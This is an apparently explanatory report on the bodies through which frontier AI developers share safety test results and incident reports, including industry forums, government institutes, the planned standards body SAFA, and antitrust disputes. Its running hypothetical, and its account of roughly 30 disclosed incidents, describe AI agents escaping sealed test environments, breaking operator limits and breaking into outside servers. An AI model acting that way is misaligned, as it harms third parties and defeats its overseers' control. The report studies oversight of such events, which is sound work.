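# Where frontier AI developers share safety tests and incident reports

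## Kinds of safety information and the bodies that receive it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, test what a new model can do and how well its safeguards hold. They also record occasions when a model did something it should not have done. Rival developers could use this information to fix the same faults in their own models. Governments need it to judge the danger to the public, and a company whose computers a model has broken into needs it at once. The information passes through industry forums, evaluators whom the developers invite, national testing institutes, security agencies, regulators and international networks, and no single body collects it all. Most of these bodies and arrangements are only a few years old. The word **venue** covers any body or standing arrangement through which a developer passes safety information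 to someone outside the company.

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act by itself over many steps. The agent is working on a security exercise in an environment the developer believes is sealed. It finds a gap in the network settings, reaches the internet and logs in to another company's server. Who must the developer tell, who else may it tell, and who will it tell in practice?

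Which authority a developer must tell depends on where it does business and what damage the agent did. The European Union's AI Act and a California law in force since January 2026 both require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority. Each law has its own threshold, and an intrusion that hurt nobody may not meet it. No US federal law places a similar duty on AI developers specifically. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of critical infrastructure against hackers, has written a rule that would require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the White House was still reviewing that rule on 11 November 2026, and for now CISA only encourages organisations other than federal agencies to report.

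The list of those the developer may tell is longer. In October 2026 CISA published ten voluntary practices for such events with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Under these practices, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a developer should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised and meet any legal duties that apply. It should then volunteer details to the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and to CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre at NIST. CAISSI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in autumn 2026, following an executive order.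 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The developer may also warn its rivals, call in an outside evaluator, or publish details of the event.

Developers' record of notifying outside parties affected by incidents is uneven so far. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, which shows that a victim may wait months to hear. Mitiga has an interest in the subject, and the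 count excludes any incidents the developers did not disclose.

### Four kinds of safety information

People often use one name for reporting to an authority, warning rivals and helping a victim, but these are different activities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of six frontier developers, distinguishes them by timing, direction, purpose and participants. This section treats testing information as a fourth category.

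**Information sharing** is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety knowledge, without any particular event prompting it. Developers, researchers, governments and civil society groups can all give and receive information, with the aim of learning about a danger before it does harm. A developer might tell its rivals about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards, or informally brief an agency on a capability that worries its staff. In the case of the escaped agent, the developer might explain which network setting the agent exploited so that others can close the same gap, without naming the company whose server the agent entered. Participants share in the hope of receiving information in return, so the arrangement depends on trust. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing soon loses its value if participants expect it to bring them penalties, lawsuits or a commercial disadvantage.

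**Incident reporting** is formal notice to a designated authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. The notice is usually due within a fixed period after the event, and information flows one way, from the company to the authority, for the purpose of oversight. The law usually requires reporting, but developers can also report to a government voluntarily, as they are invited to do in the October practices. Reporting is therefore easier to distinguish from sharing by checking whether a defined event triggered the message and a designated authority received it than by checking whether the law required it.

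What gets reported then depends heavily on how the event is defined. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a **control incident** as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break limits set by its operator. A **near miss** did no harm but could foreseeably have become an incident. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, because it argues that a broad duty buries serious reports under trivial ones and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently. Both are real problems for any reporting system, but the prospective reporters are using them to argue for a narrower duty on themselves, and they do not settle whether an authority should hear of near misses at all. The federal agencies took a middle course by defining both kinds of event and requesting voluntary reports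 of them.

Deadlines raise a similar dispute. The Forum wants reporting periods long enough for thorough analysis, because a company that has to explain an incident within days may get the explanation wrong. CISA's pending rule suggests a way to avoid this problem. A company would report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident had occurred, even if it didn't yet know the cause, and would send supplementary reports as it learned more (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

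**Incident response** is the work of containing an incident, repairing the damage and finding the cause. It happens in real time, with information moving in whatever direction the emergency requires. The developer's technical, legal and security staff lead it, with help from forensic consultants, outside lawyers and, in serious cases, government agencies. For the escaped agent, response would mean stopping the agent, cancelling any passwords it obtained, preserving the logs and helping the server's owner trace what it did there. A reporting desk does not by itself do this work, and the Forum points out that an authority can receive reports for years without gaining any capacity to act on them.

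Much of the guidance that responders now use assumes an attacker outside the system. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on cyberattacks that involve AI systems and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed incident information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

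**Testing information** consists of the results of safety and capability tests, together with the model access that an outsider needs to run them. The Forum treats some of this as information sharing, for instance when a developer briefs an agency on early findings from red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses. An institute that receives only results relies on the developer's choice of tests, but with access it can choose its own, within the time and on the model version that the developer grants. In return for access, the developer gets findings about what the model can do and whether its safeguards work. This exchange is most useful before a release, when the developer can still change the model or hold it back. If the developer in the example had let an outside team test its agent beforehand, the team might have discovered that the agent looks for ways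 out of its environment.

### Powers and controllability

The bodies that receive this information differ in what they can do to a developer and in how much say the developer has over them.

**Powers** are what a body may lawfully do to a developer: demand information, inspect, publish, fine, or block a release. A body ranks high if it can do several of these things without the developer's consent and low if it can only ask. Only legal authority over the developer counts. The NSA can gather a great deal of intelligence, but the October practices give it no right to a developer's incident logs, so it ranks low as a place to report a control incident. Governments also have influence because they are customers and could pass new laws, which may well affect what a developer discloses but does not count as a power here.

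**Controllability** is the extent to which developers decide what a body asks for, keeps and publishes, who runs and funds it, and whether they stay in it. It is high where developers fund the body, agree among themselves on the topics and can withdraw. It is low where a statute sets the questions and the deadline, officials decide what to publish, and a developer can avoid these requirements only by leaving the market. Many venues fall in between because developers control some of these things but not others. For example, a company that invites an outside evaluator does not write the evaluator's conclusions, but it decides whether to invite the same people again.

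| Type of venue | Example | What it receives | Powers | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum, an association of six frontier developers | Shared information on flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None in law; members answer to one another under their own agreement | High: members set the topics and the permitted uses |
| Invited evaluator | METR, a non-profit that measures how far models can act on their own | Testing information; incident logs if a developer hands them over | None | Fairly high: the developer grants access and sets its terms, but the evaluator forms its own judgement |
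| National institute | UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute | Testing information, including access before release | Low: access rests on the developer's agreement | Medium: government runs and funds it, but a developer can refuse access |
| Security agency | The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses | Low in this role | Medium: the developer decides whether to report, but not what the agency does next |
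| Regulator | The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission | Documents and incident reports that the law requires | High: it can demand information, evaluate models and require changes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Low: the law sets the duties and allows no exit short of leaving the market |
| International body | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes | Testing methods and the results of joint exercises, mostly from governments | None over developers | Medium: governments run it, but tests of unreleased models need the developers' consent |

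The placings are judgements based on each body's formal position, and they could change quickly. CISA, for example, would move up the scale of powers on the day its rule took effect. A single scale from industry forum to regulator would miss differences in who controls each body. An industry forum and a national institute both have little legal power, but a government chooses the institute's staff and questions, while the forum's members choose the forum's. If developers preferred the forum to the institute, fear of penalties could hardly be the reason, since neither can impose any.

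### How the venues arose

The first arrangements were eight voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the US government on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies joined them in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In the July fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials announced that the companies would share information on managing AI risks with one another and with governments, civil society and academia. In the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies undertook only to "work toward" sharing and to establish or join a forum that "can" help them exchange information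 on new capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards. They also promised to draw on independent experts in testing major releases and to publish reports on the results, though only for models more powerful than any then on the market. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. None of them obliged a company to notify anyone of an incident, and Fortune (2023) reported that they did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

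Britain and the United States each created a government institute in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024 a group of governments agreed to link such institutes in a network. Developers got their own channel in March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information. The EU's legal obligations for the most capable models began to apply in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's slides for the NIST workshop in May 2026 describe the group as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". From July, developers disclosed a series of cases in which agents had reached external companies and government services. The federal practices appeared on 16 October, and four days later the NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt them,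 though adoption remained voluntary.

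## The case for bodies run by the developers

The first argument for keeping safety information among the developers is that they have the most relevant knowledge. A handful of companies train frontier models, and their staff run the tests, read the logs when an agent misbehaves and find out which fixes work. When one company discovers a way round a model's safeguards, the teams that maintain safeguards at the other companies can make the most use of the discovery. Some legislators agree. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models, according to Scripps News. He also said that the companies had no consensus on what the rules should be.

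A developer that knows of a weakness in its own model has reasons not to share it. Describing the weakness shows rivals where the model is poor. If the description leaks, customers may leave, a plaintiff's lawyer may use it and a regulator may open a case. In return, the developer gets only what the others choose to tell it. Supporters of industry bodies conclude that competitors will share such knowledge only where doing so cannot lead to a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial loss. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May 2026 brief that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if joining a sharing arrangement could trigger a legal duty to report. A government that demands the information might therefore get less of it.

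Developers also have a reason for secrecy that is unrelated to profit. A jailbreak, a prompt or technique that defeats a model's safeguards, is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum says it wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish because of their "information hazards", meaning that accurate information could help someone do harm. A small group of defenders can share a working attack and fix the weakness before many people know of it.

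Developers sometimes share without such protection. They published the roughly 30 agent incidents that Mitiga counted, even though this exposed them to lawsuits and official inquiries. Where an incident had reached an outside party, however, that party might have disclosed it first. The argument that developers share only under protection is more convincing for flaws and unfinished findings that no outsider would otherwise discover, which are what the industry's main channel handles.

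### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its executive director described it to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). It has the US tax status of a business association and has allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. All six members are parties to the March 2025 sharing agreement.

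A member that wants to share information must first place it in one of three categories. The table gives the Forum's own examples, and its last column applies each category to the escaped agent from the opening example.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What the developer of the escaped agent might share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to mislead a model, corrupted training data | The weakness in the safeguards that let the agent ignore its limits |
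| Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an intrusion | Nothing, unless an outsider had manipulated the agent |
| Capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy | How well the agent found and used the gap without help |

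The categories cover what a developer learned from an event, not the event itself. This suits the agreement's purpose, since a rival needs the technical lesson but doesn't need the victim's name. However, the channel does not help the victim or an authority trying to count incidents.

Members then share the information through legal and technical arrangements built by the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum, these keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The Forum does not explain in its public accounts how the arrangements work in practice, such as who inside a member firm may read a submission or how long the firm may keep it.

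Finally, the agreement restricts how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. Members may use the information to detect threats, monitor for unusual behaviour or unauthorised access, strengthen safeguards against known attacks, and find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They may also use it to develop models more safely, evaluate models, conduct safety research, prepare incident response plans, and write internal policies on safety and security. Suppose Anthropic sent the group prompts that made its model explain how to culture a dangerous virus. Microsoft could run the prompts against its own models and train those models to refuse them, but it could not use the prompts to persuade a customer that Anthropic's product was unsafe.

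The limit on use addresses the fear of commercial loss. The Forum also keeps its topics narrow because, it argues, a broad mandate would swamp members with unprioritized reports, and the most useful findings might not reach anyone able to act on them. With defined topics, it can bring together teams already working on the same technical problem.

As part of safe development, a recipient may use shared material to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples) for closing known safety gaps. This is the hardest permitted use to police. Training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more accurately can also make it a better product, and probably only the recipient's own staff could tell whether a particular training run stayed within the agreement.

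#### What members have shared, and what outsiders cannot check

The Forum says its members have shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May 2026 it reported that the exchange's first year had led to concrete improvements across the member firms. The exchange also helped the Forum develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or someone planning an attack.

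These claims come from an interested party, and its two published accounts give outsiders little to test them with. The accounts include no count of the items shared and no breakdown by company, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six firms contribute. They give no example of a flaw that one member repaired because another had reported it. They also don't show how long members wait before reporting a flaw, or whether any recipient has broken the rules on use.

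Supporters can reply that the members hold one another to account. Six firms that meet repeatedly will notice if one of them receives reports but never contributes any, and they can respond by telling it less. This only works up to a point, because members cannot see what a rival has held back. A company could regularly submit minor jailbreaks and keep its most serious finding to itself. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the contents of reports, but a much weaker one for withholding their number. The Forum could answer much of the criticism, without exposing any flaws, by publishing yearly totals for each category and the usual delay between discovery and sharing.

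Sharing information between companies can work well for them and still leave governments poorly informed, and there is some evidence that this has happened. In June 2026 Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress that the hacking ability of the newest models followed a trend of nearly two years and should not have come as a surprise. To the extent that it had caught policymakers off guard, he called it a wake-up call. The Forum's members had agreed more than a year earlier to share information about capabilities including offensive hacking. The Forum also publishes general material on its website, and many developers brief the US government separately. Even so, by Meserole's account, awareness among policymakers remained low.

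The Forum plans to address part of this by trying voluntary sharing with frontier developers that are not members, and it is exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. Both steps would make the information more useful, but they would also add recipients whom current members trust less. If the supporters are right about why companies share, members will become more guarded as the group grows.

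### Tests that laboratories run on each other

Two developers can also work together directly, without going through a forum. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and in August they published the results, including unflattering findings about each other. Each company was well placed to test the other's models because it had already built tests for its own, and its testers had no reason to share the other's assumptions about where the faults would be. Unlike the Forum's agreement, the exercise also produced a public record that outsiders could read and dispute.

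The two companies' commercial relationship was much less friendly at the time. In early August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests to a model. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude*, Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with its models. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would keep some access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation, but did not explain how this would work under the wider ban.

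The dispute supports the claim that competitors share only when sharing does not hurt their business, because a rival with access to test a model for dangerous behaviour can also study the model's strengths. The dispute also shows a weakness in direct exchanges. The company under test can withdraw access for reasons unrelated to safety, so a competitor testing its models may lose access when competition is fiercest.

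A contract could reduce this uncertainty, and OpenAI and Anthropic discussed one in 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the terms, citing a report in The Information. Each company would get API access to the other's commercially available models to look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour, and neither would keep the other's data. A binding contract would make access less dependent on each company's willingness at the time, and the rule on data would address the fear that testing was a cover for copying.

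The terms also limit what the tests could achieve. Testers confined to commercially available models will find faults only after release, when the developer can no longer simply hold the model back. The ban on keeping data could make a disputed result harder to reproduce. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops frontier models, suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release. That would catch faults in time, but it would also show each company what its rivals were about to sell.

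Reports conflict on what became of the contract. The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, described an agreement that was nearly reached. Rai wrote on 22 September that the companies were still negotiating. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote for an investors' website that they had dropped the deal at the contract stage. In its October review, Fladgate, a London law firm, still described the talks as continuing. Nobody has reported a signed agreement. The 2025 tests show that rivals can examine each other's models and publish what they find, but nothing yet obliges either company to do it again.

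### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who was then running Google's AI work, proposed a body that would set rules developers must follow. Neither the Forum nor an exchange between two laboratories does this. Hassabis gave up that role in August and now chairs DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

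Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would test the most powerful models before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that US brokers fund and a federal regulator supervises. Under his proposal, the government would oversee the body, industry would fund it, and independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, Scripps News reported. He expected most of the money to come from industry because the body would have to attract world-class specialists and pay for computing power for large-scale testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

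Under this design, companies would supply the money and much of the expertise, and officials could step in if the body went easy on the companies that funded it. The idea had some support in Washington at first. Shortly after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets.

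The public half of the plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), published on a Chinese financial news site, attributed the failure to open opposition from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became further involved. The three companies had wanted a supervised body and are going ahead without a supervisor partly because the government declined the role. This weakens the suspicion that they designed the plan to avoid oversight.

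On 24 September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on the new version, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Earlier that month, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. The Information's account of the name, functions and timetable relies on unnamed sources.

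According to 李's account of that report, SAFA would have four main functions:

1. It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
2. It would support outside testing of models before their release.
3. It would turn the voluntary promises that developers have made since 2023 into specific practices.
4. It would set qualifications for independent auditors, the outside specialists who check whether a company does what it claims.

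The rules on incidents would add most to the existing arrangements, because the Forum handles no mandatory reports. Their value would depend on who received the reports, and the published accounts don't specify this. If reports went only to SAFA, the founding companies would learn of one another's failures sooner, but the public might learn nothing. If SAFA required members to notify victims and publish a summary, it could do more than many laws now require. CNA quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as wanting "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, which he considers unavoidable with any new technology.

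The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's testing centre, still called CAISI in September, already does some of this work, and some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. They want SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's, but nobody has said how the two would divide the work.

Independence would be harder to secure than expertise. According to 李, the people under discussion as scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but METR depends on developers for access to their models, and Christiano would be helping to set rules for OpenAI. The group had not approached everyone on its list, so the final line-up may be quite different.

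SAFA is still a plan. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and news coverage up to early December 2026 contains no first-hand confirmation that they have.

#### Rules without a sanction

One criticism of the plan is that SAFA's enforcement powers are still undefined, as Stan noted in September. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, has argued more generally against letting developers police themselves. In the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), he called such arrangements "no substitute for hard law" and said they leave companies a lot of freedom while new generations of models arrive within weeks of one another.

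Supporters argue against penalties in the exchange of technical knowledge because a company punished for what it volunteers would soon stop sharing. This reasoning does not apply to incident reports. A rule that a developer must report an intrusion within a set time is useful because it applies even when the developer would rather stay silent. Without a penalty for silence, reporting is in effect voluntary. SAFA could create penalties by contract, with members agreeing in advance to pay fines, to let the body name those who break its rules, or to lose their certification. But a member could still resign and, unlike a broker that leaves FINRA, stay in business.

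A voluntary agreement with the White House may provide some outside pressure. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, met officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Someone will have to decide who is competent to audit a frontier model, a job proposed for SAFA. On the current timetable, the companies may choose their first auditors before SAFA has set out what an auditor should know.

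### Who would write the rules

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest US laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, CNA reports, disputed who drafts them, who may take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere has backed up its claim to favour oversight by signing the Paris call for AI safety and security with Anthropic, OpenAI and seven other companies. Signatories promise to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

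SAFA's founders have a fair answer to the simple charge that it is a cartel. A cartel normally restricts what its members sell, or shuts others out, to raise profits. The three companies that founded SAFA would bear its first costs themselves. According to 李, the group expects to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of evaluations, so those developers would not have to pay for tests that only a very large company could afford.

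This reply doesn't resolve Gomez's concern about who writes the rules. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so three companies could later extend the rules to competitors who did not help draft them. Even voluntary standards can become a condition of doing business if large customers or government buyers start to ask for them. Google could easily afford an expensive audit, which might be a major expense for Cohere. Hassabis's proposal partly addressed the concern by including open-source representatives and a government supervisor. The plan no longer includes the supervisor, and no published account of SAFA confirms that it still includes the representatives. The founders could meet the objection by opening the drafting to smaller firms, tying each duty to a measured capability, and scaling compliance costs to company size.

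Meta objects to common standards altogether. Fladgate summarised Zuckerberg's position in September as being that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta holds that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products and that no single body, public or private, should govern AI. The position has some force, because a company that releases a dangerous model risks its reputation and its customers, and a mistake in a common standard would spread to everyone.

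These incentives are weakest where information would help somebody else. A company that finds a jailbreak has a strong reason to fix its own model, but gains nothing directly by telling a rival whose model has the same flaw, even though the public is exposed to both. Meta seems to accept this in practice, since it is a party to the Forum's agreement and took part in the December meeting on external auditors. Its opposition is therefore to a shared authority over standards, and does not weaken the case for exchanging information.

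A person who had worked on Forum business, whom 李 does not name, questioned whether founding such organisations solves the underlying problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body. Three months earlier, Meserole had told Congress that building on existing channels would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions, though he was talking about information sharing, and SAFA would do different work. Half of the Forum's members now want a second organisation, but they have not yet explained publicly why the Forum could not set the standards.

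### The antitrust dispute

Competitors who meet to discuss their products have to consider antitrust law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was unreceptive. According to Fladgate, he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers that protect the leading companies.

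Four consumers also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US statute against agreements in restraint of trade, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint draws on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The agreement is only alleged, and executives who agree in public have not necessarily made a deal. But companies that saw public remarks used as evidence within days have a new reason to be careful about what they tell each other.

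Much of the dispute lumps together activities that pose very different risks to competition. When one developer tells another about a jailbreak, the second can fix its product and compete harder, and customers lose nothing. An agreement to release models more slowly, even for safety reasons, limits what customers can buy, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent. Common testing rules fall in between, because requiring every model to pass a particular test can protect the public but also delay a competitor.

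Ferguson's suspicion is therefore a weak objection to the Forum's agreement. The six members report that they have exchanged information since 2025 without asking for an exemption, under arrangements meant to comply with existing law. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance, a more modest request than a waiver. The guidance would cover what security information companies may share under current antitrust and export control law, and when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. It would let cautious company lawyers approve useful exchanges while leaving the FTC free to act against a real cartel.

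SAFA is more exposed because its founders are direct competitors who would be writing rules that might one day decide when a rival can release a model. Under Hassabis's original plan, a public authority would have overseen those rules, giving the companies a better defense against the charge that they were serving themselves. The White House's retreat removed both the oversight and that defense. The companies could lower the risk by publishing SAFA's standards, admitting any developer that meets them, and keeping prices and release plans out of the discussion. A waiver covering agreements on the pace of development would need a much stronger justification than the exchange of safety information.

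## The case for government institutes and invited evaluators

A company takes much less commercial risk by showing an unreleased model, even with the safeguards switched off, to a government institute than to a rival developer, because the institute has nothing to sell.

Institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI also have no power to punish. A developer that shows a regulator a model capable of planning a cyberattack may be handing over evidence against itself. An institute can only tell the developer what it found and suggest a fix. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar argument for private exchange between companies, but an institute's findings go to publicly accountable officials rather than rival companies.

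Governments also know things about attackers and weapons that developers don't. A company can ask its model how to make a nerve agent and check whether the chemistry in the answer is right. But to judge whether the answer would help a real weapons programme, an evaluator needs to know where such programmes tend to get stuck, and much of that knowledge is secret. Officials with security clearances can use it to write tests without showing the developer the answers.

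### What American developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, each a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release. They would also jointly research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. After testing a model, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the developer, working closely with UK AISI. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have stopped sending models without breaking a contract.

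On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have carried out a dangerous request. The agreements allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

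*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reported that five companies were giving the government early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then renegotiated their own agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not one of the five and was not required to join.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not released. But the agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST does not say how many evaluations took place at each stage. The total therefore does not show how often CAISI saw a model early enough for the developer to change it.

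The developer and participating officials see the results, and the institute can publish an assessment if the administration allows it. Because several agencies supply evaluators, a finding can also reach departments that have power over the company. Neither announcement gives the institute itself a way to delay a release. NIST expects the 2026 agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides whether to make changes.

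Suppose CAISI had tested the escaped agent a month before its planned release and warned the developer about it. The developer could have fixed the problem, postponed the release or gone ahead on the original date. Ignoring a clear warning would be risky, because if the agent later broke into someone's server, officials would know the developer had been told of the danger. That risk may influence a careful developer, but it would do little to stop one that believed a rival was about to release first.

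### The voluntary review before release

President Trump opened a second route into government on 2 June 2026, when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. A developer can first ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA sets the threshold with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

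Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as coming before public release, which would mean officials see the model later. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that offered access for only a week would still be taking part. A week may be too short for evaluators to build tests around an unfamiliar system.

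The review is narrower than CAISI's agreements because the order defines a covered model by its ability to hack. CAISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers could fall outside the review.

A bad result does not give officials the right to stop a release. According to the order, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Even so, Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days, and suggests that the voluntary scheme could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight.

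Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is. On 4 August officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies, but Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. That reason does not apply to the procedure, so officials could publish how long they usually have with a model, which agencies see the results and what they do when a model fails.

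#### The export controls of June 2026

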